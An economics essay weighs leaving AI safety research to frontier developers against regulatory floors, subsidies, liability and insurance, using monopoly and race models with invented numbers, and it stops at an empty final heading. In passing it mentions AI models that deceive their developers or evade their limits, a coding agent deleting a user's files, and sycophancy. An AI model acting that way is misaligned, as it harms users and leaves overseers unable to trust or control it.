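# Should Regulators Set or Subsidise AI Safety Research, or Leave It to Developers?

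## The choice between developers and regulators

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They also do research meant to lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system, known as safety research. They largely decide for themselves how much of it to do, although much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. Economists have long studied a similar problem in firms that pollute. A government can leave a polluter alone, order it to reduce the damage, or help pay for that work, and it could treat AI developers in the same ways.

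Suppose a developer must divide a thousand researchers and a fixed stock of chips between capability and safety work for the coming year. Customers will pay for a model that writes better software. Research into detecting when a model is hiding what it does may prevent a great deal of damage, but customers will pay for it only to the extent that the damage would have affected them. The company also gives up some capability for each researcher it moves from software to safety.

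Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned investors that the precautions it takes "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. The warning is in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning doesn't show how large the slowdown is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was, if anything, understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

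### Who bears the harm

A developer bears part of the harm its models cause, through lawsuits, lost reputation or damage to its own systems. External harm is harm to people other than the developer and its paying users. If someone uses a coding model to steal a hospital's records, for example, the patients have no contract with the developer and may never receive compensation from it. The internalised share, written θ, is the fraction of external harm that the developer bears. If a failure does $100 million of damage to outsiders and the developer pays $10 million of it, θ is 0.1, and a manager who looks only at the accounts will treat the failure as a $10 million problem.

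Some protection against harm is a public good, meaning that one person can benefit without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded. For example, a lower chance of an AI-assisted epidemic protects even people who paid nothing for it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) calls the reduction of catastrophic risk a public good across both countries and generations, which markets and governments are both likely to underprovide severely. This claim is inferred from theory, not measured. It complicates the case for regulation, because when a national government pays for safety research, much of the benefit also goes to foreigners and people not yet born, who have no vote.

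A spillover is a benefit from one developer's research that others receive without paying for it. If OpenAI publishes a better way to stop models from giving out dangerous instructions, Google can use it the following week. Publishing makes the work more valuable to the world, but OpenAI has paid to improve a rival's product and may prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

Competition to be first has a similar structure. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal treat it as a standard externality problem, because whoever is first takes the gain while a much wider group bears the risk of haste. They see this problem among researchers building careers, among companies, and among countries. A rule that corrects the incentives of companies in one country would leave the rivalry between countries unchanged.

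Two benchmarks help in judging any policy. The social optimum, or first best, is the level of research and deployment that maximises total benefit minus total cost, regardless of who gains or loses. For an AI model, this includes both how many people work on its safety and how many people use it. The second best is the best outcome a regulator can achieve when it controls research but not how widely the developer deploys. For example, an agency might be able to require more work on preventing misuse but not control the subscription price.

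### A single seller with a harmful product

A monopolist sells too little. To win one more customer it has to lower its price, and unless it can charge each customer a different price, it also loses the amount of the cut on everyone who was already paying. So it stops expanding sales while there are still people willing to pay more than it would cost to serve them.

A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the effect. Serving a subscriber costs $20 a year. At a price of $60, 40 million people subscribe, and each $1 price cut adds another million. Competing sellers would push the price down to $20 and serve 80 million people. A single seller would make the most money by charging $60, which would exclude the 40 million people who would subscribe at $20 but not at $60.

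If the product is harmless, that is a loss. But if each subscription also does $40 of harm to outsiders, and the seller bears none of it, a subscription is worthwhile overall only if the buyer values it at $60 or more. The monopolist's 40 million subscriptions then happens to be the right number, and competition would have doubled it. If the harm were $20, the right number would be 60 million and the monopolist would still sell too few. If it were $60, the right number would be 20 million and even the monopolist would sell too many. High prices reduce use and not charging sellers for harm increases it, so a government that corrects only one of these problems (by breaking up the company, for example) can make things worse.

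Suppose next that a research project would cut the harm from $40 to $10 a subscription. With 40 million subscriptions, it would save outsiders $1.2 billion a year. The seller will not pay for the project, because it bears none of the harm and its customers would notice no difference. The project is worth $1.65 billion to a regulator who can also set deployment, because a safer product should reach 70 million people. A regulator who controls only research cannot secure the extra $450 million in benefits.

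That ordering depends on the numbers. If the harm starts at $80 and research reduces it only to $60, the product should not be on sale before the research is done, and the project is worth $200 million a year in the first best. In the second best it is worth $800 million a year, because the regulator cannot limit sales and research is the only protection left. How much research to ask for therefore depends on whether the developer is deploying too little or too much, and for AI that question is unsettled.

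### What counts as safety research

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe AI safety and alignment together as the problem of making systems behave in line with human values and intentions. Defining safety by harm is easier to apply to misuse. A model that does exactly what a criminal intends is still dangerous, so under that definition, work on blocking such requests counts as safety research, as does work on models that deceive their developers or evade the limits set for them.

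Safety testing differs from safety research in that it applies existing methods to a particular model, for example to find out whether it could plan an attack on a power grid. Testing lowers the harm only if someone then changes the model or holds it back. Research produces methods that work on later models and often on other companies' models, which creates the spillovers. The border is not sharp, because inventing a new test is itself research.

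Compliance paperwork is the records, reports and audits a company uses to show an authority what it has done. Officials may need it to enforce any rule, but it does not make models safer by itself. A law that counted all "safety spending" alike would let a developer meet its duty by spending on lawyers instead of research.

Work that serves both safety and capability is a harder problem. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, mention OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. Too much training on what users liked had made the model less useful. A developer that fixes this both removes a possible harm and improves its product, and it would do so without prompting from the state.

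Finding software flaws is a harder case. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find them unaided, and partner organisations had already used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws that June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that AI found many of them. The same skill also helps an attacker who finds a flaw before its owner does, so an official would have no obvious way to classify the work that produced that skill.

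The overlap matters for policy because developers already have a commercial reason to do such work. A subsidy may pay for research that would have happened anyway, and a legal minimum for safety research may change nothing if this work counts towards it.

### Three arrangements

If the developer decides, it will spend on safety research until the last dollar returns only a dollar from avoiding lawsuits, keeping customers or preserving its reputation. The advantages are that the company knows its own systems, can see which lines of research are promising and can move people between projects in a week, and that no official has to define safety research. Its founders may also care about more than profit. But the developer's decision ignores most of the harm its systems could do to others and most of the benefit others would get from its research, and a company that wants to do more may fall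 behind its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

A regulator can instead set a research floor, a legal minimum on safety research that the law might measure by money, computing power, staff or results. The developer pays, and may pass part of the cost on to its customers. A floor of 10% of research staff changes nothing at a company that already has 12% working on safety, but forces one with 4% to hire or move people. Someone has to choose the number, however, and Goldstein and Salib are scathing about the government's ability to make such choices. They argue that official quality standards would be a disaster because leading experts disagree deeply about where AI is heading. They are criticising utility-style control of prices and products, and their argument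 has much less force against a minimum number of researchers. It does apply to a floor that prescribes results, because officials would have to know in advance which results are worth having.

The third possibility is that the state pays part or all of the cost. With a subsidy rate r of 0.4, a $10 million project costs the developer $6 million and the taxpayer $4 million. The developer still chooses how much research to do, so officials don't have to set a level, but they must be able to tell safety research from capability research or they will end up funding capability research. A partial subsidy also works only if the developer gains something from the research. The seller in the invented case gains nothing from the safer product, so it would turn the project down even if the state paid nine-tenths of the cost. It would have no reason to refuse only if the state paid the full cost (r =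 1), and the state might then equally give the money to universities or do the research itself, provided that the developer lets outsiders study its models.

Governments can combine a floor with a subsidy. They can also leave research to developers and raise θ by making them liable for more of the harm they cause.

### How concentrated the frontier is

The simplest economic models of this choice have a single developer. Some legal scholars, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, think the AI industry could end up with just one. Training a leading AI model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little, which favours one large supplier. A product with more users also gives its developer more data to improve it.

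Goldstein and Salib disagree. They count roughly four companies at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI), each of which has plausibly had the best model at some point in the past two or three years. Other developers release models that anyone can download, about six months behind these companies and at a fraction of the cost. They also argue that user data matters less since companies began to improve models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers.

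Measurements of capability mostly support them. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. That count is by model, so it overstates turnover among companies. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed the company's own GPT-5.4 Pro. But the gaps are small. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro, far inside the margin of error. Epoch AI also found that downloadable models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

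Sales give a more mixed picture, and the ranking depends on what one counts.

| Measure, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the largest AI assistants, July to September | 81.4% | 6.8% | 5% |
| Main platform for AI agents, survey of 162 enterprises, August | 33% | 11% | 24% |
| Ramp's business customers who pay the company, October | 40.6% | 44.8% | not given |
| Ramp customers' spending on AI computing, week to 15 November | 37.2% | 58.7% | not given |

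The best evidence for a dominant firm is the consumer figures from the analytics agency Graphite, reported in *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). They cover visits to the assistants' own sites and apps, and seem to leave out the AI-written answers that Google now shows in 62% of American searches. The survey comes from Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) covers only companies that use Ramp's cards and spending software, many of them technology firms, and *Anthropic Aktie*, an article for German investors, relays Ramp's weekly spending data. Together the two leaders had about 96% of that spending, so the market is far from crowded even if neither is a monopolist.

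Ramp found that the average price of a given amount of AI text fell 21% in a month. This fits strong competition, but it is weak evidence on its own, since a monopolist whose costs were falling would also cut its prices. Customers' readiness to switch is better evidence. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports data from Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests on to many AI models. Use of a typical model there peaks within four weeks of launch, and the top model in October took only about 14% of spending. But Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of all spending on the platform, according to Hürriyet Daily News, so customers there switch models much more readily than they switch companies.

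Frontier AI as a whole is therefore not a monopoly, and an economic model with a single developer is a limiting case. In the invented example, that model gives 40 million subscriptions and perfect competition gives 80 million. A market with a few strong rivals would normally fall somewhere between. The single-developer model is most accurate for a temporary leader, which can charge monopoly prices for capabilities no rival offers. GPT-4's year in the lead fits that description fairly well, but a lead of seven weeks hardly does, because a developer commits to a research programme long before it knows whether it will be ahead when the results arrive.

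It would also fit a merged project in which companies or governments pooled their researchers and chips. A binding agreement among developers to slow down together would have part of the same effect, because they would no longer be competing on speed, and that competition makes safety research a disadvantage for them.

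## How one dominant developer chooses its safety research

A developer with no rivals can choose its safety research by considering only its costs, its customers and the harm it expects to pay for. A short algebraic example shows how these interact. Like the subscription example above, it is invented, and its numbers are not estimates for any real company.

### Setting up the choice

The developer chooses how many subscriptions to sell, q, and how much safety research to do, x. Subscriptions are measured in tens of millions and money per subscription in tens of dollars, so one unit of total benefit is $100 million a year. The most any customer would pay is A above the cost of serving them, and to sell q subscriptions the developer has to charge A − q above that cost.

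Before any research, each subscription does harm D to outsiders. Research lowers this to D − x and costs kx²/2, so each further cut costs more than the last. If k is 4, cutting the harm by $10 a subscription costs $200 million and cutting it by $20 costs $800 million. D is an average over good years and bad, so if 50 million subscriptions do $40 of harm each, the total of $2 billion a year could come from a steady stream of small frauds or from a 1% chance each year of a $200 billion disaster.

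The developer bears the internalised share θ of the harm. Its profit is its revenue, less that share, less the cost of research:

profit = (A − q)q − θ(D − x)q − kx²/2

Society's surplus includes what subscriptions are worth to buyers, whatever they pay, and all of the harm:

surplus = Aq − q²/2 − (D − x)q − kx²/2

The developer does the research once, and it makes every subscription safer. Research is therefore worth more when more people use the product, and anything that changes the number of users also changes how much research is worth doing.

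### Solving for the amount of research

Start with the developer. A little more research costs it kx at the margin and saves it θ on each of its q subscriptions, so it stops where kx = θq. It sells subscriptions until one more would add nothing to profit, at q = (A − θ(D − x))/2. Together these give

x = θ(A − θD)/(2k − θ²)

provided that θD is less than A. If θD is larger, the developer expects to lose money on every subscription and leaves the market.

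At the social optimum, research saves a full unit of harm on each subscription, so kx = q. Everyone who values a subscription at more than the harm it does should have one, so q = A − D + x. The solution is

x = (A − D)/(k − 1)

if k is above 1 and D is below A. If D is above A, nobody values the product enough to justify its harm, and with research this expensive the best course is not to sell it.

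The developer does less safety research than is optimal for two reasons. It counts only a fraction θ of the harm it prevents, and, as a monopolist, it sells fewer subscriptions, so it has fewer to make safer. Making it liable for all the harm removes the first reason but not the second.

A regulator who sets x has to allow for how the developer will then set q. If θ is above zero, a safer subscription costs the developer less, so it sells more of them. One more unit of research raises q by θ/2, and each extra subscription is worth A − q − (D − x) to society, which can be negative. The regulator's best choice balances both effects against the cost:

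q + (θ/2)(A − q − D + x) = kx

Substituting the developer's rule for q gives

x = [(2 + θ)A − θ(4 − θ)D] / [4k − θ(4 − θ)]

or zero if that is negative. This is the second best. The table sets A at 10 and k at 4, and gives surplus in units of $100 million a year.

| Harm D | Share θ | Research, developer decides | Surplus | Research, regulator sets it | Surplus | Research at the optimum | Surplus |
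|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 1.25 | 20.6 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 17.8 | 1.26 | 18.8 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.86 | 16.2 | 1.38 | 16.6 | 2 | 24 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 2.6 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | −32.5 | 1.25 | −29.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 0.19 | −7.2 | 0.04 | −7.1 | 0 | 0 |
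| 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Moderate harm

In the first row, each subscription does $40 of harm and the developer bears none of it. The developer does no research and sells 50 million subscriptions at $50. A regulator would have it spend about $310 million on research, which would save outsiders $625 million. The net gain would close nearly half the gap between 17.5 and the optimum of 24. The rest would remain because 80 million people should have the product and the regulator cannot make the developer serve them all.

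If the developer bears half the harm, it does some research without being told to, but it also raises its price to pass on part of the new cost, and sales fall from 50 million to 41 million. The customers it loses valued the product at more than the harm their use would have done, so surplus rises only from 17.5 to 17.8. When the regulator sets research, surplus is 18.8, compared with the 20.6 it could achieve when the developer bore none of the harm, because a monopolist already sells too little and bearing harm makes it sell even less.

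If the developer bears all the harm and decides for itself, surplus is 16.2, lower than if it bore none. Taxes on a polluting monopolist can backfire in the same way. Without a regulator, surplus in this example is highest when the developer bears about 0.3 of the harm, but it is still only 18.1. Surplus doesn't measure who gains and who loses, however. Victims who receive compensation may reasonably prefer the arrangement with the lower surplus, and fairness is a separate argument for liability.

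### Severe harm

At $80 of harm per subscription, the ranking reverses. A developer that bears none of the harm still sells 50 million subscriptions, when the right number is about 27 million, and society would be better off without the product. If the regulator sets the research level, surplus rises to 0.6. The regulator requires almost twice as much research as at the optimum (1.25 against 0.67) because, as in the earlier subscription example, it cannot limit sales.

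If the developer bears half the harm, it cuts sales to 31 million, and surplus reaches 2.3 without a regulator. If a regulator also sets the research, surplus rises to 2.6, close to the optimum of 2.7. Most of that improvement comes from lower use. The developer does only 0.39 of research, and it would do even less, 0.29, if it bore the whole harm, because research would bring little return on so few sales. At this level of harm, its research is greatest when θ is about two-thirds. The size of the developer's safety team can therefore be a misleading measure of a liability law's effect.

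When the developer bears none of the harm, the regulator's best amount of research is the same at every level of harm. Sales stay at 50 million regardless, and a $10 cut in harm is worth the same whether harm starts at $40 or $80. An official could therefore choose the amount without knowing how dangerous the product is. This assumes that a given amount of research removes a fixed number of dollars of harm. If it removed a fixed percentage, research would be worth more for a more dangerous product.

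### When the developer does too much research

In all but one of the rows where the developer stays in the market, it does less research than the regulator would want. The exception is the row with $140 of harm and a share of one-half, where the developer chooses 0.19 and the regulator only 0.04. Safer models cost the developer less to sell, so it sells more of them, and each one still does far more harm than it is worth to its buyer. The regulator therefore chooses less research to avoid encouraging sales.

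This can happen only if the last subscription sold does more harm than its buyer would pay to have it. If the developer bears half the harm, it begins once harm exceeds $122.50 a subscription, although no customer would pay more than $100. Correcting the research would then improve surplus by only about $5 million a year, from a loss of roughly $717 million, while keeping the product off the market would avoid the whole loss. The remedy is therefore to limit deployment. Liability could also do this, since a developer that had to bear more than 71% of this harm would withdraw the product voluntarily.

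A research floor would change nothing in this row, but in the other rows a floor set at the regulator's figure would have the effect the table shows. Nobody has a good estimate of D, so we don't know which row is closest to a real AI product. D is probably small compared with what people would pay for many everyday uses, but it may be very large for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. A developer may sell both uses in a single subscription.

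### What sets the internalised share

θ is fixed in the algebra, but in practice it depends on the courts, the developer's finances and reputation, and what its owners stand to lose. It also varies by type of harm.

A court can make a developer pay only if someone can trace the harm to that developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It mentions intimate images made without consent, which cause victims psychological and social harm. Each victim would have to find out which model produced the image and show that its developer was at fault, and many would give up before then. For such harms, θ may be close to zero even if the law is strict on paper.

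*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper, describes a similar problem with AI agents, systems that act for their users with little supervision. Firms that deploy agents without checking them keep the gains, while the systemic risk falls on everyone. The paper calls for liability rules that make firms bear the risk of rare disasters. The table supports such rules when the harm is severe, but if a monopolist's product is moderately harmful, they could lower total surplus by raising its price.

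#### Limited assets

A developer cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets would not cover the damages a court might award against it. If a developer with $20 billion in assets caused a $200 billion disaster, it would bear only a tenth of the harm, even if the law held it responsible for everything. In a $2 trillion disaster, it would bear a hundredth. So θ, the share of the harm the developer bears, falls as the disaster grows.

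This also affects which research the developer prefers. Suppose the $200 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. Research that halves the chance saves society $1 billion a year on average and saves the developer $100 million. Research that halves the damage saves society the same amount but saves the developer nothing, because $100 billion in damages would still bankrupt it. Liability for damages therefore gives the developer some reason to work on preventing disasters but none to work on containing them.

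The economist Beard pointed out an effect in the other direction in 1990. A company bankrupted by a disaster loses everything it still has, so any money it had already spent on precautions would have been lost anyway. This lowers the effective cost of precautions by a percentage equal to the chance of disaster. At a 1% chance, a $100 million research programme effectively costs the company $99 million. The law and economics scholar Shavell noted that this discount is too small to matter for rare catastrophes.

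*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines how far this applies to today's developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. He asked which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, his estimate of the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many start-ups plausibly could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. His figures are from 2025, and both companies have grown a great deal since.

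Trout was surprised to conclude that limited assets are not the main problem. In the standard theory, a company can lose only what it owns today, but its owners also stand to lose its future profits. A start-up with little cash but a very high valuation therefore has a great deal at stake, even if its victims could never collect that much. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. He admits this is a hunch, but it is a reasonable one for a $20 billion accident. It does not hold for an accident a hundred times larger, which no developer could pay for.

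#### Insurance

Insurance can raise or lower θ. If the premium doesn't depend on the developer's precautions, the developer has less reason to prevent harm that the insurer will pay for, which economists call moral hazard. If the insurer can observe those precautions and charges less for better ones, each safety improvement saves the developer money every year. The premium can then make up for limited assets, because the developer pays in advance for harm it could never pay for afterwards. But a developer that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster has little reason to insure against losses that would otherwise fall on its victims, so the state would have to make insurance compulsory. Trout cites studies of environmental liability which found that companies with few assets take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

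The market is some way from pricing AI risk like this. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that don't mention AI. They call this silent coverage. Premiums on these policies don't vary with how safe the AI is, so the policies probably lower θ where they do pay out. Insurers have begun to respond by excluding AI losses altogether. The companies they used to cover must then bear those losses themselves, which restores the incentive but means victims can recover only what those companies own.

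Pricing is difficult because the risk changes so fast. Insurers normally study past claims, but Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an AI agent can do unaided doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide. They suggest that insurers test systems directly. Several of them work for insurers or brokers and would benefit from a larger market. Even so, the group thinks insurance as it exists will not be enough for society-wide disasters, such as attacks with biological weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. Their suggestions include a mutual, which is an insurer owned by the companies it covers, and a government backstop.

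A mutual insurer makes sense for several developers that can watch one another. With one dominant developer, it would just be the company insuring itself, which Trout would forbid. Under a government backstop, a developer that expects the state to pay for a catastrophe bears less of the harm itself, unless the state charges it a premium that reflects the risk.

#### Reputation

After an accident, a developer can also lose customers who were not hurt by it. If the incident is small but vivid, the lost business may be worth more than the harm. Reputation is a weaker incentive to prevent harm that nobody traces to the developer, and reputational losses cannot exceed the value of the company.

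It is unclear whether dominance strengthens the effect of reputation on safety. Customers of a single developer have nowhere else to go, so fewer of them may leave. But the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects a comparable AI accident to do the same to the AI industry. A single developer would bear all of that loss instead of sharing it with competitors. The theoretical work Trout reviews generally finds that reputation does more to keep products safe when there is less competition, though that work concerns harm to customers, not to outsiders.

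#### The owners' own exposure

Some of the disasters that AI developers worry about would hurt their owners along with everyone else. A developer won't necessarily take these risks most seriously, because its owners would bear only a tiny share of the harm. If eight million people held shares in the developer, through pension funds for example, and a catastrophe struck all eight billion people equally, the owners would suffer a thousandth of the harm.

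For the few people who run the company, self-preservation may count for much more than that fraction suggests, since profit is worth little to them if they die. But they will act on it only if they believe the danger is real. Trout lists overconfidence among the biases he expects in a young industry full of start-ups, and optimistic founders could discount even a risk to their own lives. They may also think that someone else would build the system anyway, so holding back would not protect them. The managers' personal exposure therefore gives them a motive for caution, but it doesn't reliably match what everyone else has at stake.

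### Harm that falls on the customers

Some of the harm falls on the people who pay for the product, not only on outsiders as assumed so far. For example, a coding agent might delete its user's files. A developer has a commercial reason to prevent this, because people will pay more for an agent that does not delete their files. The question is whether a monopolist with this incentive would choose the right level of safety.

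*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) gives the classic answer. A monopolist improves its product when the improvement lets it raise the price. The most it can charge without losing any customers depends on the marginal customer, who only just thinks the product worth buying, whereas the improvement's value to society depends on the average across all customers.

Suppose a developer with 50 million subscribers could add a safeguard against deleted files. The value subscribers place on it is spread evenly from $2 a year, for a hobbyist, to $20 a year, for a hospital worker. The average is $11, so the safeguard is worth $550 million a year in total. But the developer can raise its annual price by only $2 without losing the hobbyist, which would bring in $100 million a year. If the safeguard costs $300 million a year, the developer won't build it, even though it is worth more to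 subscribers than it costs.

Now suppose that the keenest users are enthusiasts who hardly care about losing files, while others hesitate because they do care. The valuations are then reversed, and the safeguard is worth $2 to the keenest users and $20 to the least keen. The developer can raise its price by $20, even for enthusiasts who value the safeguard at $2, and collect $1 billion for a safeguard that is still worth $550 million to users in total. It would build the safeguard even at a cost of $800 million.

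A monopolist can therefore make its product either too safe or not safe enough for its users. Amir, Gama and Maret (2019), in *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing*, restate this result formally. At a given level of sales, quality is too low if a further improvement is worth more to the average customer than to the marginal one, and too high if it is worth less. Quality is always too low if its effect on the price the developer can charge shrinks as sales grow, and always too high if that effect increases. When the price is fixed, perhaps by a regulator, quality is always too low because the monopolist cannot charge existing customers for the improvement.

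These comparisons hold either sales or price constant. Sheshinski let both vary in a 1976 study. According to Amir and colleagues, he showed that when the marginal customer cares less about quality than the average customer, theory rules out only one outcome, in which a monopolist sets its price below the social optimum and its quality above it. Price and quality can therefore both be too low. Amir and colleagues constructed an example in which a monopolist sells a product of quality 1 at a price of 2, when the social optimum is quality 3 at a price of 9. A low price for an AI model therefore does not prove that its developer serves customers well.

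Little evidence exists so far on which customers are marginal for AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. If hesitant buyers worry most, a dominant developer has a strong reason to reassure them, and may even invest too much in doing so. But the survey figure does not show how much the keenest buyers care, so the two groups cannot be compared. Spence recognised that a regulator would face the same problem, because officials can infer from prices how much the marginal customer values quality, but they need to know how much the average customer values it.

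Customers must also be able to tell how safe a product is. Trout's review finds that the less they can see of its safety, the further precautions tend to fall below the efficient level. Customers easily notice when a model deletes their files, but a model that gives subtly bad advice may keep its customers for years. Tsoy (2026) found in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that even a developer whose customers judge safety correctly may do too little about it if the developer has to bargain over fees with the businesses that use its model. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks.

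### Harm that falls on customers and outsiders together

Many AI failures would hurt both users and non-users. A model that leaks data, for example, exposes its users and the people they write about. *Environmental Protection, Consumer Awareness, Product Characteristics, and Market Power* (Boyer, Mahenc and Moreaux, 2007) analyses a comparable case, in which a monopolist's pollution does one unit of damage to everyone and an extra amount β to those who use the product. A cleaner product costs more to make.

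Buyers in this analysis will pay for less pollution only to reduce β, the extra damage they suffer from using the product. They suffer the general damage whether or not they buy, and one person's purchase hardly changes it. So when everyone buys the product, the monopolist takes account of only β out of a total damage of 1 + β. If using the product adds a quarter to the damage a person suffers, that share is 0.25 out of 1.25, or a fifth. The customers' self-interest then has the same effect on the monopolist's choice of technology as a θ of 0.2 in the earlier notation.

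Boyer and colleagues then return to the second best, where a regulator sets the pollution per unit and the monopolist sets its own price. The regulated monopolist pollutes less per unit and charges more. It also sells more, unless it was already serving everyone, in which case its sales stay the same. Customers will pay enough extra for the cleaner product to more than cover its higher cost. A safety rule that raised the price of an AI model might likewise increase its use. Whether that would be welcome depends on whether too few or too many people were using it before.

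For AI, the result depends on whether people can avoid the harm by not buying. Someone who worries that a chatbot will leak their medical history can cancel their subscription, and the developer loses a sale. Cancelling doesn't protect anyone from an AI-assisted epidemic, so the developer loses nothing by ignoring that fear unless its customers act on principle. Commercial pressure therefore favours research on harms that customers can avoid by leaving, and gives the developer hardly any reason to prevent a catastrophe that would affect customers even if they left.

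## How rivals and business customers change the choice

A developer with rivals has to worry that one will reach the next capability first, and that the others will copy any safety method it pays for. It also has less control over its price, so more people use the product. In 2026, economists published several analyses of how these pressures affect safety. Most suggest that a dominant developer would be more careful than competing ones, but they cover different kinds of harm, and not all of them measure safety research.

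### Speed against safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of finishing first, while safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

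When more developers share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. To use invented numbers, two developers with 500 researchers each might put 400 of the thousand on speed, while ten developers with 100 each might put 700. A developer that moves faster takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, and that combined chance is larger when there are more rivals. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

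When the number of developers exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though each expects to lose from it on average. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Suppose that AGI is worth $1 trillion to whoever builds it safely, that a catastrophe would cost each developer $500 billion, and that the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A single developer would expect to lose $200 billion by building AGI, so it would not build it. But if there are five equal developers and four will race regardless, the fifth expects to lose $400 billion if it stays out and $360 billion if it joins, because joining gives it a one-in-five chance of winning the $1 trillion if there is no catastrophe. Staying out makes sense only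 if its absence would bring the chance of catastrophe below 72%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions under which companies race at an expected loss the "suicide region". The paper finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger instead of deterring the race. If the size of the catastrophe hardly affects the decision to race, a larger one means that companies race at an expected loss in more cases. The paper also finds that well-designed liability would deter unsafe release, because it adds a cost that a company can avoid by holding back.

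In the analysis by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of developers. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each developer can do more safety work alongside its capability work. Above a critical number of developers, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few developers, as could general financial support when there are many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. It is hard to know whether today's four or so frontier companies count as few or many, because the critical number depends on the size of the prize and the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

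Consolidation makes developers more careful about a disaster that would ruin them too, but gives them no new reason to care about harm that falls only on outsiders. This analysis does not make that limit clear.

### How much the number of developers matters

Gan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas in Gan's model each new developer brings its own computing power. Safety research always gets 5% of that power, so a slower race helps by giving researchers more time to produce results before the most dangerous systems arrive.

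A developer in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the expected danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, a measure of impatience. The prize for winning makes up a fraction π of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning it. With three developers, Gan sets this hurdle at about 8.3% a month. Impatience alone accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. For a single developer the hurdle would be 0.25%, the same as for an industry that chose one pace for everyone.

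| Developers | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the most dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, at one jointly chosen pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. The row for three developers comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to reproduce it. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, but it depends partly on the assumption that developers share a fixed total danger. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, developers may race less hard as their number grows, though the total danger still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, up to five developers.

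### Slowing down first

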